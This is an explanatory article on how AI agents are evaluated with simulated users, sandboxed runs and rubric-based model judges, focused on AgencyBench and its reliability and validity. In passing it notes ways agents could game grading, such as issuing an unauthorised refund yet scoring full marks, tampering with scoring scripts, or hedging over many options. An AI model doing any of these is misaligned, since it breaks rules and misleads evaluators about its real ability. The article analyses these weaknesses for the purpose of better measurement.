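# Evaluating AI agents with simulated users, sandboxes and rubrics: how it works and how far it can be trusted

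## What it means to evaluate an agent without human raters

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as a shell for running commands, a file editor or a web browser. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Some recent benchmarks run without human participants or raters. A second language model plays the user who set the task, an isolated computing environment runs what the agent builds, and scripts or other models score the result against a list of criteria. Whether these scores can replace human judgement is a question about measurement, whichever model ranks first.

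A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out its commands and pass the results back to it. According to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and this software together. The score therefore reflects how well the two work in combination.

### Why an agent's work is harder to mark than a quiz

An answer key works for a quiz but not for a task that can be done well in many different ways. Suppose a parent asks an agent for a two-player game of draughts that runs in a tablet's browser. The deliverable (whatever the agent hands in) is a folder of source files that make up a web page. One agent may draw the board from images and another from coloured squares, and players may drag the pieces in one version and tap them in the other. Any of these could be a good game. The same is true of professional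 software, where two programs can satisfy one request with different internal structure. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore scores what a program does and ignores how closely it resembles a reference solution.

An evaluator who defines the expected result too narrowly can fail an agent that did well. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer got a better outcome than the expected solution would have given, but the attempt failed the test.

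The work is also long. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how programmers use coding agents, cites reports that agents succeed on half of the coding tasks that take people 12 hours. Mistakes compound over tasks this long. If the agent chooses a poor way to store the position of the pieces early on, the "undo" button may fail much later, and nobody could tell why by looking at the button.

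Real users rarely state everything at the start and then wait in silence, so a test that gives the agent a complete specification and checks only the final files leaves out part of the job. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects and found that users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. The figure may well differ elsewhere, because the sample consists of open-source developers who chose to install a logging tool and so leans towards early adopters. A language model also did most of the labelling, after a comparison with human labels. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, likewise treats the typical first request as brief, incomplete or vague, with user and agent settling the rest over several rounds.

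### The two jobs people did

When people take part in such a test, they do two separate jobs. Someone answers the agent's questions and comments on its drafts during the work, and someone marks the result afterwards. The marking may need more than one kind of person. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, note that end users judge whether their problem is solved, but domain experts are needed to judge whether the agent followed the company's rules.

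Both jobs are slow. The person who gives feedback has to be available whenever the agent stops, and has to look at the draft before saying anything useful about it. The person who marks has to play the game, including the unusual cases where errors are easy to miss. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, evaluators also give each agent several attempts at each task. Testing five agents on 100 tasks, with three attempts at each, takes 1,500 sessions. At one hour of human attention per session, that is more than 37 working weeks of 40 hours, and each new agent adds another 300 sessions. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents, describes the reliance on human feedback as a "bottleneck" and automates both jobs.

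In its comparison of grading methods, Anthropic describes human graders as expensive, slow and often dependent on access to experts, but also as the "gold standard" against which developers calibrate automatic graders. An automated pipeline therefore still depends on human judgement, and somebody has to check now and then that its grades agree with those of human graders.

### What takes their place

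Three components replace the people, and the draughts game can illustrate each of them.

The *simulated user* is a language model that plays the person who set the task. It answers questions, gives feedback or adds requests. For the draughts game, the evaluator might give it a description of the parent, saying that the child is six and needs large pieces. When the agent presents a first version, the simulated user might point out that ordinary pieces can move backwards, which the rules forbid. Benchmarks differ in what information they give this model and when they let it send messages.

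The deliverable runs in the *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that the evaluator can reset. The sandbox is usually a *container*, a package that holds a program with the files and software it needs and runs isolated from the rest of the machine. Docker is a widely used system for making containers. The isolation protects the evaluator's computer from code that nobody has read. Resetting the sandbox gives every attempt the same starting point, so files left over from one attempt cannot affect the next. Inside the sandbox, a script can open the draughts page, tap a piece, tap a square and save a screenshot.

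Running the deliverable matters because an agent's account of its work is weak evidence about the work. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The *rubric* is a list of criteria, fixed for each task, that the evaluator uses to score the deliverable. Each criterion, or *rubric item*, is either met or unmet. For a draughts game, one item might require twelve pieces a side, another that the game refuses illegal moves, and a third that a child can comfortably tap the pieces with a finger. An *automated judge* is the script or model that decides whether each item is met. A script can check the first two items by counting the pieces and trying illegal moves. The third suits a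 *vision judge*, a model that works from screenshots or recordings. The simplest score is the fraction of items met, so a game that meets two of the three scores two thirds.

Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid solution departs from the expected pattern. Model-based graders can handle open-ended work and nuance, but they may score the same work differently from one run to the next, and they need to be calibrated against human judgment.

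The simulated user thus takes over giving feedback, while the rubric and its judge take over marking, and the sandbox supplies the evidence to examine. These roles can overlap. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that language models standing in for users both produce the user's side of the conversation and evaluate the agent's performance. A model could be good at one and poor at the other. Many benchmarks use only some of the components. SWE-bench, which gives agents real problem reports from software projects and then runs the projects' tests, has no simulated user.

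### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is whether repeating a measurement gives the same score, and *validity* is whether the score supports the conclusion people draw from it.

Suppose the draughts rubric requires a way to start a new game, and the script for this item searches for a button labelled exactly "New game". If the agent labels its button "Play again", the script will mark the item unmet on every run. This judge is perfectly reliable, but its mark is not valid evidence of whether players can start a new game. Anthropic gives a similar real case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task requires a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

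Grading errors can also favour the agent. τ-bench checks the final state of a database and whether the agent's replies contain certain facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the simulated shop's rules by issuing a refund without the customer's explicit consent and still receive full marks.

A model judge that gives the same draughts page 5 out of 10 in the morning and 8 in the afternoon is unreliable, and a single mark from it is not enough to conclude much. Averaging ten of its marks would help, but averaging would not correct the script with the wrong button label, which makes the same error every time. High agreement between repeated runs is therefore desirable, but it cannot establish validity.

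Validity also depends on the conclusion drawn from the score. A score of nine items out of ten may be good evidence that the page does what the rubric lists. It is weaker evidence that the parent and child would enjoy the game, and even weaker evidence that the agent would have done as well with a real parent who lost patience after the second draft.

Writers on agents also use "reliability" to mean how consistently an agent succeeds, which is different from the reliability of the instrument used to measure it. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.75, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. With a simulated user, the two kinds of reliability are hard to separate, because the user's wording changes from run to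 run along with the agent's and may cause part of the spread in the scores.

### From telephone dialogues to coding agents

Simulated users are older than the language models that now play them. They come from research on spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for booking flights. Designers used to write a few conversational strategies by hand and try them on real callers. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains that this took many test subjects and made each round of improvement slow and expensive. The results were also hard to interpret, since a caller may be dissatisfied for many reasons and even the order of the strategies can bias the answers. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed replacing real callers with a statistical simulator that chose the caller's most probable next action given only the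 system's last action. Because it had no memory of anything earlier, the simulated caller could ask to fly from New York and, one question later, name New York as the destination. Later simulators gave the caller a fixed goal. In 2007 *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues) added an agenda, a stack of things the caller still has to say. Suppose the caller wants a bar that serves beer, but the system offers a wine bar and asks about prices. The caller's correction goes on top of the stack, above the answer about prices.

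In those years, researchers used simulators mainly to train dialogue systems. The systems learned by trial and error, and a simulator could supply more conversations than people could. One training run of the 2007 system used 60,000 simulated dialogues, while the trial with human subjects that followed recorded 160. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), an overview of the field, describes the gap between simulator and humans as the major limitation of training this way. By then researchers were also building simulators from neural networks that learned user behaviour directly from data. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025), which describes three generations of simulators, the latest based on language models, notes that the neural simulators were harder to inspect than agenda-based ones and needed enough data to learn from.

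τ-bench, a June 2024 benchmark for agents, uses a language model to play the customer. The model receives a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and who is in debt, sad and "very brief". The conversation can go differently every time, but the instruction allows only one correct final state of the shop's database, so a simple comparison with that state can replace a human rater. The team ran trial conversations and revised the instructions until they found no ambiguity left. According to Zhou and colleagues, language models now also stand in for users in fields as different as clinical diagnosis and social interaction.

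Simulated users appeared early in programming research but became widespread only later. Wu and colleagues trace them back to TiCoder, published in 2022, and MINT, published in 2024, both of which used short, standard programming exercises. CodeAssistBench moved to questions about real software projects in 2025. In 2026, Wu and colleagues used recorded behaviour as the basis for simulated users in SWE-Together, which rebuilds 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents as tasks. Its simulated user pursues the original person's aims but speaks only when the new agent's progress calls for it. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing customer-facing agents, has simulated users that click through a web page as well as talk. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, October 2026) turns existing one-request coding benchmarks into conversations and uses a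 second model to check each of the simulated user's messages before the agent receives it. A workshop on user simulation at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper.

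## How the automated loop works in AgencyBench

In AgencyBench, the judges score each submission out of ten. If the score is below six, the simulated user sends comments and the agent tries again. Li and colleagues released the benchmark in January 2026 and published a revised version in July at ACL, a major language technology conference. The paper's appendix includes the prompts for the judges and the simulated user, along with one complete scenario that readers can follow through every stage.

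### What the experts write for each task

Twenty experts, including AI researchers and software engineers, collected tasks from real use and turned them into 32 scenarios. Each scenario is a project of one to five increasingly difficult tasks, and the results of earlier tasks carry over into later ones. The scenarios contain 138 tasks: 50 in game development, 29 in general programming, 19 in research, 15 in front-end web development (what visitors see), 15 in back-end development (what runs on the server) and 10 that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

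For each task, the experts wrote a *query* (what the user wants), a description of the deliverables, a rubric, and the scripts that run the evaluation. Four other experts reviewed every task and sent it back for revision unless all four approved it. Their agreement is good evidence that the tasks are clear and the scripts work, but weaker evidence that the rubrics reflect what ordinary users care about, because the reviewers were specialists.

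The agent receives the query and the description of the deliverables, while the judges and the simulated user receive the rubric. The published scenario is about Gomoku, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones and the first to get five in a row wins. The first query is for a web page with a centred 15 × 15 board, labelled axes, a start button and a legend. The deliverables are an HTML page, a style sheet that makes the board 640 pixels wide, and a JavaScript file with a function that returns each element's position on the screen.

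The rubric is much more exact. The board must measure 640 pixels, give or take four, and sit within six pixels of the centre. The page must contain 225 elements with a particular class name, one for each intersection. The start button must sit about 96 pixels across and 96 pixels down. Neither the query nor the deliverables mention the class name or the button's position, so an agent could only get these right on its first attempt by luck.

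### From the workspace to a score

The agent works in a *workspace*, an isolated set of folders with tools for editing files, running commands and searching the web. Li and colleagues say a typical scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In their measurements, the average scenario took 21 to 105 rounds of tool calls, 1.2 to 4.1 million tokens, and 18 to 84 minutes, depending on the model.

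When the agent finishes a task, the system copies the deliverables to a Docker sandbox on a remote machine. A script there opens the page and operates it with mouse clicks and key presses while taking screenshots and recording video. In the second Gomoku task, which adds turn-taking, the script clicks H8, H9, then H9 again. The game should accept the first two stones and reject the third.

The recordings and source files then go to a separate *evaluation space* for scoring. Each task has its own workspace and evaluation space, so tasks cannot interfere with one another. Keeping the two spaces separate should also make it harder for an agent to read or alter the scripts that score its work.

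If a task has an objectively checkable answer, a rule-based script scores it. The script runs a series of checks, such as whether the agent produced a certain file, and converts the share that pass into a score from 0 to 10. Language models judge the other tasks. A text judge, Claude-4-Sonnet, reads the deliverables. For games and front-end tasks, a vision judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, also examines screenshots and recordings, and the final score is the average of the two judges' scores. Both judges run at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random.

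Each judge must return a whole number from 0 to 10, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a comment that justifies the score. The two prompts describe the scores as follows.

| Score | Text judge | Vision judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The code does not work or misses the core problem | The images are missing or irrelevant, or they show a broken system |
| 3–5 | The code runs, but major features are missing | The page loads, but key interactions are missing or the design is far off |
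| 6–7 | The core works, but unusual cases or minor constraints fail | The main elements work, but some polish or some states are missing |
| 8–9 | The code meets all functional requirements, with trivial flaws of style | There is clear evidence for almost every rubric item |
| 10 | Flawless | The images match every requirement exactly |

These bands do not match the simple count that Li and colleagues use to explain their results, where meeting six of ten rubric items earns 60%. Suppose a Gomoku page meets nine of ten items but never recognises a winner. Counting items gives 90%, but a judge following the bands could reasonably treat the fault as a missing major feature and give the page 5. The model judges' scores are therefore closer to an overall grade than to a count.

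The vision judge must also mark any feature that is not visible as "Not Demonstrated". This rule stops the judge from giving credit based on assumption, but an agent also loses marks for a working feature if the script never triggers it.

### What the simulated user receives and returns

A task passes if its score is at least 60%. Otherwise the simulated user, which is also Claude-4-Sonnet at a temperature of zero, writes to the agent. Its prompt casts it as a supervisor of acceptance testing, the stage at which a client decides whether to accept finished software. It receives five things:

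- the judge's verdict, with the score, confidence and comment
- the pass threshold
- the full rubric
- the deliverables
- any screenshots or recordings

The simulated user must state that the submission is rejected because of its score, list exactly which rubric items the agent did not meet, explain why the agent failed each one in terms of what the user required, and give explicit instructions for the next version.

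The prompt includes a sample reply about a program that crashes on nested data and lacks a visible "Submit" button. The reply describes both failures and includes the instruction "Implement recursive parsing logic", a technique for handling nested data, so the agent learns what is wrong and how to fix it. Most customers could not write such a message, though a colleague reading the rubric could.

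Li and colleagues describe the loop slightly differently in their main text. They write that if an agent meets six of ten items, the simulated user returns the other four with the reasons they failed. But six out of ten would pass under their own pass mark, so the agent would receive no feedback.

Claude-4-Sonnet is both the text judge and the simulated user, so the same mistake can affect both roles. If the model misreads a file when it grades the work, it may well misread it again when it writes the instructions.

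### The Gomoku scenario, round by round

Li and colleagues publish both judges' marks for all five Gomoku tasks. The averages below follow from those marks.

| Task | Text judge | Vision judge | Average | Main faults in the judges' comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the board | 2 | 8 | 5 | Text judge: board too small and off-centre. Vision judge: only a lack of polish |
| 2. Let players take turns | 8 | 8 | 8 | Small flaws in the ring around the latest stone |
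| 3. Detect wins and replay games | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | An error in the function that checks for a winner, and an empty log file |
| 4. Save and restore games | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | Loading a saved game restores no moves |
| 5. Add diagnostics and test scenarios | 8 | 8 | 8 | Lines of stones not detected, and repeated labels in a table |

The first task fails, and the two judges contradict each other. The text judge gave it 2, a clear failure, because the board was 600 pixels wide instead of 640 and the start button and legend were out of place. The vision judge gave it 8, a clear pass, and marked the size, centring and positions as correct. Unless they measured different parts of the page, one of them was wrong, and the average of 5 matches neither result. A script could have settled the matter by measuring the board.

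The score of 5 triggers a feedback round. A simulated user that follows its prompt would reject the page, list the board's width and the positions of the button and legend as failures, and tell the agent what to change. To explain the button's failure fully, it would have to reveal the 96-pixel position, which only the rubric contained. The agent would then edit the style sheet, the sandbox would run the page again, and the judges would score the new version. Li and colleagues do not print the feedback message or a second score for this task. In the next task, though, the vision judge described the layout as correct, as one would expect after a successful repair.

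The agent then receives the second query and continues from the same files. Each later rubric repeats the earlier requirements, so an agent that breaks the layout during the fourth task loses marks on that task.

The third and fourth tasks pass with 6.5 despite serious faults. A person who had asked for a way to save and restore games would probably complain if a restored game was missing its moves. The loop sends the agent no feedback about this because the score is above six. The pass mark therefore determines which faults the agent gets feedback on, as well as how many tasks count as successes.

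### The metrics

The main result is the *average score*, the percentage an agent earns from the rubric-based marking. Its definition does not specify whether this is the score for the first submission or for the last one after feedback. Three other measures describe the loop.

Average attempts = total attempts in a scenario ÷ number of tasks in it

Pass@*k* = tasks that reach 60% within *k* feedback rounds ÷ number of tasks in the scenario

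Efficiency = average score ÷ average attempts, or average score ÷ tokens used (in millions)

Suppose an agent in the Gomoku scenario passes the first task on its second attempt and the other four on the first. It makes six attempts at five tasks, an average of 1.2. A lower average is better because the agent needed less help. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 had an average score of 56.5% and averaged 1.46 attempts per task, so its attempt efficiency was 56.5 ÷ 1.46, or 38.7. The score is presumably measured after feedback, since dividing by attempts makes most sense in that case, but this is inferred from the formula.

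It is also unclear what Pass@1 measures. Li and colleagues define it as success with up to one feedback round, which implies that the agent may already have received a message from the simulated user. Elsewhere they treat it as the result of the first attempt, before any feedback. The second reading fits better with how they count attempts, since an agent that passes immediately is counted as having used one "round". If the literal definition is right, none of the pass rates measures what an agent can do without feedback. The choice of definition also affects how to interpret the gains from Pass@1 to Pass@2, which are large for some models.

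An earlier version of the benchmark avoided this problem. *LIMI* (2025), a project on training agents with little data, used an AgencyBench of ten tasks, one of which was also a Gomoku game. It reported the percentage of requirements met in the agent's first response separately from the percentage of tasks completed within the three rounds allowed. For GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, the two figures were 37.8% and 47.4%.

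The published pass rates also do not seem to follow the formula, which counts tasks. All 18 are whole multiples of 1/32. GPT-5.2's Pass@1 of 28.1%, for example, is 9/32. This suggests that Li and colleagues counted whole scenarios as passed or failed. If the limit was two attempts per task, GPT-5.2's average of 1.46 attempts means that it passed about 54% of tasks at the first attempt. Counting scenarios would explain why its Pass@1 is only about half that, since passing a whole scenario is harder than passing a single task in it.

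### Scores and later versions

As of January 2026, the five closed models tested, which are available only through their developers' services, averaged 48.4%. The four open models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 32.1%. Individual scores ranged from 27.0% for Qwen-3-235B-A22B-Thinking to 56.5% for GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the scores are now mainly useful for understanding the benchmark.

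The overall average depends on the mix of tasks. Gemini-3-Pro scored 8.5 percentage points above GPT-5.2 on games but 29.7 points below it on back-end tasks. A benchmark with fewer games and more back-end tasks would have widened the gap between their overall averages.

The software around the model matters at least as much as whether the model is closed or open. On ten scenarios, Claude-4.5-Opus scored 71.3% with Anthropic's agent software, 50.8% with the benchmark's own and 47.1% with OpenAI's. The 20.5-point difference between the first two is larger than the gap between the averages for closed and open models.

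The July version keeps the main scores and adds a second comparison of the same model with the same three sets of software. In this comparison, OpenAI's software scores highest after the second round, with 7.14 out of ten, followed by Anthropic's with 6.86 and the benchmark's own with 6.59. Li and colleagues do not explain why the order changed, and until someone does, neither table is a safe basis for choosing between the three.

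In February 2026, the same research group used the benchmark again in *daVinci-Agency*, reporting that GLM-4.6's score on AgencyBench's programming tasks rose from 11.9 to 15.9 after training on 239 records of long programming projects. The baseline and the other models' scores are identical to the January figures, so the team probably compared a new run with old results. The category has 29 tasks, so going from zero to full marks on a single task would raise an agent's score by roughly the same amount. Some of the improvement could be ordinary variation between runs.

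### The argument behind the score

Whether the score can replace human judgement depends on what people want to conclude from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies validity theory to machine learning, draws on Kane's 2013 account of this idea to set out a procedure. Researchers first state the conclusion they want to draw and the conditions it depends on. They then collect evidence for and against each condition and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

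At most, a high score could show that the agent would also have done well with a real person giving feedback and experts marking the result. This follows only if six premises hold.

1. The feedback does not hand over what the test is meant to measure. If the simulated user tells the agent how to repair a fault, a later pass is weak evidence that the agent could have found the repair itself.
2. The feedback is correct. An agent that obeys a mistaken instruction may damage good work. In a check by Li and colleagues, experts rated the simulated user's reasons 4.69 out of 5 for consistency with reasons that other experts had written.
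3. The simulated user acts as people do. Real people overlook faults, change their minds and describe problems vaguely. An agent that works well from an exact list of failures may do badly with them.
4. The sandbox run shows how the deliverable behaves. The script for the third Gomoku task plays out a win along one horizontal row, so it would not expose a game that fails to recognise diagonal wins.
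5. The rubric covers what matters. The Gomoku rubrics fix the start button's position to within six pixels but contain no item on whether people enjoy the game.
6. The judge applies the rubric as experts would. Li and colleagues report a kappa, a measure of agreement whose maximum is 1, of 0.93 between the scores of their model judges and those of human experts, yet in their own example the two judges differ by six points on one page.

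Strong evidence for one premise cannot make up for the failure of another. If the simulated user has given away the answer, even a perfect judge can only confirm that the agent followed instructions. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) expresses a similar idea as multiplication. If the task design preserves 70% of the valid signal, the simulated user 80% and the judging 75%, the whole pipeline preserves at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). These percentages are illustrative, and the formula is a rule of thumb that assumes independent errors. Its result can be too high when models from one provider fill several roles, because they may share the same biases. AgencyBench has this weakness because it uses one Claude model as both text judge and simulated user.

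More modest conclusions need fewer premises.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Agent A's first submissions meet this rubric better than agent B's | The sandbox run and the judge treat both agents' work alike |
| An agent can repair its work when told exactly what is wrong | The feedback is correct, the sandbox run is informative, and the judge is accurate |
| An agent's first submissions are good work by expert standards | The sandbox run is informative, the rubric covers what matters, and the judge is accurate |
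| An agent would do equally well with real users and expert markers | All six premises |

Comparing two agents on one fixed rubric requires the fewest assumptions. If the comparison covers only first submissions, the simulated user is not involved, so no assumptions about feedback or human behaviour are needed. The rubric need not cover everything that matters, as long as the conclusion is only about that rubric. Even the judge can be somewhat too strict or too lenient, because an error that shifts both agents' scores equally does not change their order. But an error that favours one agent can change the order. For instance, if Claude-4-Sonnet tended to prefer code by other Claude models, the comparison between Claude and GPT agents would be unfair even if the marks were consistent.

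If the scores come from after the feedback, the comparison measures which agent produces better work with detailed help. That may be what a company wants to know if expert reviewers check its agents' work, but it is a poor guide for someone who would have to find the faults without help.

A comparison also needs enough tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) tests what share of a benchmark's tasks is needed to reach the same decisions between agents as the full set. For AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified needed 90% when any difference in score counted as a win. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% of comparisons remained unresolved even with 95% of the tasks. When one agent had to lead by at least ten percentage points, 35% of the tasks were enough. AgencyBench is not among these examples, but it has only 32 scenarios, and the models in second to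 fourth place are 1.3 points apart. Their order could easily change with a different selection of scenarios, even if the sandbox and the judges worked perfectly.

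## Kinds of simulated user and what each one knows

A simulated user knows what the evaluator puts in its prompt. In AgencyBench, it reads the whole rubric before it writes to the agent. Other benchmarks instead give it a private wish, a correct solution, or a record of what a real person once asked for. This information limits what the test can measure, and so do the rules about what the simulated user may say and when.

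| Kind | What it knows | What it may say | When it speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | A private goal and the conversation so far | Its own wishes, often only those the agent asks about | When the agent writes to it |
| Reviewer | The full task and a correct solution | Criticism and hints, but not the solution | After each attempt |
| Acceptance tester | The rubric, or another fixed specification | What the agent has failed to deliver | When the work falls short |
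| Replayed person | What a real user wanted in a recorded session, and what led to each request | That user's requests and complaints | When the agent's work calls for it |

These kinds of simulated user differ in what they know. Temperament can vary within each kind, so a customer or a reviewer can be curt or chatty. Some benchmarks mix the kinds, for instance by giving a reviewer's knowledge to a model that talks like a recorded person.

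### The customer with a private goal

The customer in τ-bench sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so it cannot check whether the agent has registered a return. It also decides when the conversation ends. Because only one final state of the database counts as correct, Yao and colleagues had to settle in advance any choice the customer might face. One customer, Mei Davis, is told that if she can have only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and that she wants to hear both amounts. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark of agents that operate business software, also hides the agent's tool calls from the customer, and it stops the conversation after 30 turns or 20 minutes.

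*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how well an agent asks questions, which a correct final database does not show because the customer may have volunteered everything. The simulated user is a traveller whose first message gives only the basic facts of the trip and what to book. When the agent asks about a relevant subject, the traveller reveals preferences indirectly. For example, someone who wants a direct flight says that they keep a packed schedule and like to spend little time in transit. If the conversation stalls for a set number of turns, the traveller volunteers a randomly chosen preference.

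Qian and colleagues separately count the preferences an agent uncovered by asking and those the traveller volunteered. When agents could submit only one option per booking, the best of eleven models uncovered 26% of the preferences by asking. Qwen3-8B, a small model, learned more from volunteered hints (18%) than from its own questions (11%). The separate count is useful because an agent can score well without understanding the traveller. When agents could submit several options per booking, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, mainly because it covered more of the possible answers. The share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%.

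Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, control the customer's knowledge more tightly. They start from tasks that an agent could complete alone in nine simulated apps, such as email and shopping, and create gaps that only the user can fill. The result is 516 tasks of three types, some of them combined:

- The request is ambiguous. The user wants to attach a note about workouts, but there are two such notes.
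- The request is impossible. The user wants to forward an email to an address that does not exist.
- The agent needs approval. The money that the user's brother sent for some shopping does not match the total price.

For each gap, the customer has a question and its answer. When the agent asks something, the simulator decides whether the question matches one of these pairs. If it does, the customer gives the answer in its own words. If not, the customer replies with something like "Please decide it yourself". A script can also use the matches to check whether the agent asked every necessary question.

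An agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks. It completed 78.1% when its prompt contained all the answers from the start, and 12.8% when the customer refused to answer any questions. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in noticing what is missing and asking for it. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 41.8% includes only tasks in which the agent also asked every necessary question, while the other two figures are based only on the outcome.

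This customer keeps to its script well. Chen and colleagues read 312 of its replies and judged four to be wrong. Unnecessary questions do not lower the agent's main score, because some may be reasonable. An agent could therefore score well even if it asked the user about every detail, so Chen and colleagues report the share of useful questions separately.

### The reviewer with a correct solution

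A simulated user acting as a reviewer knows how the finished work should look. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) shortened 545 programming problems to one sentence each and gave the short versions to ten models that write code. The simulated user saw the full problem and a correct solution, which it was told not to leak. Pan and colleagues provided the solution so that the feedback would be closer to what an expert could give. Each model had up to five attempts, and the simulated user commented after each failure.

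One problem asks how long an airline passenger in a given seat waits for lunch while two flight attendants serve the rows. The short version leaves out the serving order. Pan and colleagues tried four kinds of feedback on problems like this:

- one sentence, such as a remark that the program serves the seats in the wrong order
- a paragraph, which might add that the attendants work at the same time and outline the calculation
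- a rewritten question, about as long as the short version but with missing details restored
- comments on the code, which point to a faulty line and suggest a replacement

On APPS, one of the three sets of problems, the models passed 34% of the test cases when given the full problem. They passed 3% when given the short version and only their own criticism as feedback. One-sentence feedback raised this to 27%, and comments on the code raised it to 43%, more than the models achieved with the full problem. Pan and colleagues suggest that the reviewer supplied general help with problem-solving as well as the missing details. Extra attempts may also explain part of the gain, since a model given the full problem had only one attempt.

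This arrangement measures how well a model uses criticism, which is a different skill from programming without help. On LiveCodeBench, another of the three sets, some models moved four places in the ranking when they received feedback.

SWE-DIVE also uses a reviewer, but varies how it talks. The reviewer sees the original problem report, the reference solution and the agent's code changes. It plays one of three roles based on behaviour in the SWE-chat recordings. The *Expert Nitpicker* has a stable goal and makes small, exact corrections. The *Vague Requester* gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent. The *Mind Changer* reverses its goal partway through.

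SWE-DIVE's second model, the *conversation validator*, checks that each message fits the original problem, follows the planned steps, suits the role and gives the agent something it can act on. If a message fails, the validator returns it with a reason and the simulator writes another. This keeps the conversation to the plan, but it also filters out the unhelpful messages that real users sometimes send. The fixed tests also limit the roles. In the published example, the Mind Changer changed only its preferred method. If it had changed its goal, the agent would have been working towards something the tests do not check.

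In that example, Brehme and colleagues gave all three roles the same bug, which the agent could fix on its own by changing one line. The Nitpicker noticed code in the wrong file and an unrelated leftover change, and the agent corrected both. The Vague Requester's open-ended requests led to a large rewrite that fixed the bug but broke ten tests that had passed before. The team then added ten more tasks. Across all 11, the agent passed the target tests on two tasks with the Nitpicker, two with the Mind Changer and one with the Vague Requester. A one-task difference in a pilot this small is no evidence that vague users make agents perform worse.

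### The acceptance tester with a specification

An acceptance tester compares the work with a fixed list and reports what is missing, but testers differ in how much detail they give. AgencyBench's tester returns each failed rubric item with the reason it failed. The simulated user in *EngramBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, checks progress against a fixed plan but makes the agent reread the project's original description to find what it left out.

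AgencyBench gives agents detailed reports of their faults, so it tests whether an agent can repair faults it has been told about. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro had the same Pass@1 of 28.1%. When Li and colleagues allowed one more round, GPT-5.2 rose to 53.1% and Gemini-3-Pro to only 37.5%. If these rates count whole scenarios, as they appear to, the gap is five scenarios out of 32. This suggests that GPT-5.2 made better use of the reports, but it doesn't show which model would have noticed the faults unaided.

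### The replayed person

A recorded session shows what a real person wanted, but an evaluator cannot simply send the same messages to a new agent. If the person complained about a failing test and the new agent's tests all pass, that complaint would make no sense. SWE-Together's simulated user therefore keeps the person's aims but adapts the timing of its messages to the new agent.

Wu and colleagues kept 109 sessions, just under 1% of those in the four public collections they started from. Fixed rules removed sessions with too little conversation or code, and sessions in which the person had written most of the final change. A language model then rejected work that depended on private passwords or live services. An agent then rebuilt each remaining project in a sandbox and wrote the materials for the task. The remaining sessions have clear goals and checkable results, so the benchmark covers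 few people who are still working out what they want.

For each task, these materials list the person's aims and the *trigger conditions*, the situations in which the person's later messages would be appropriate. The simulator runs once after every completed turn of the new agent, using three sources of information:

- the aims, constraints and trigger conditions from the recording, which stay fixed
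- a summary of the agent's latest turn, including its reply and its changes to the code
- a memory of earlier summaries and of the simulator's own decisions

It then chooses one of five actions.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| NO-OP | Stay silent and let the agent continue |
| QUESTION | Ask for clarification |
| REDIRECT | Steer the agent away from an unproductive approach |
| NEW-REQUIREMENT | Add a further request |
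| CHECK-EXTERNAL | Ask the agent to inspect something outside its current work |

The simulator stays silent by default, and doing so does not use up any of the person's remaining messages. Suppose the person first asked for a crash to be fixed and, once it was, asked for a test. If the new agent's first repair fails, the simulator should hold back the request for a test and redirect the agent. If the agent fixes the crash and writes the test unprompted, the simulator has nothing left to ask for.

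Wu and colleagues report two measures of the conversation, separately from the score for the finished code. *Intent Coverage* checks the simulator's fidelity to the recorded person's aims:

Intent Coverage = 0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision

Recall is how fully the simulated user expressed the person's original requests, and precision is how well its messages stayed within their scope. *User Correction* concerns the agent:

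User Correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × nudges

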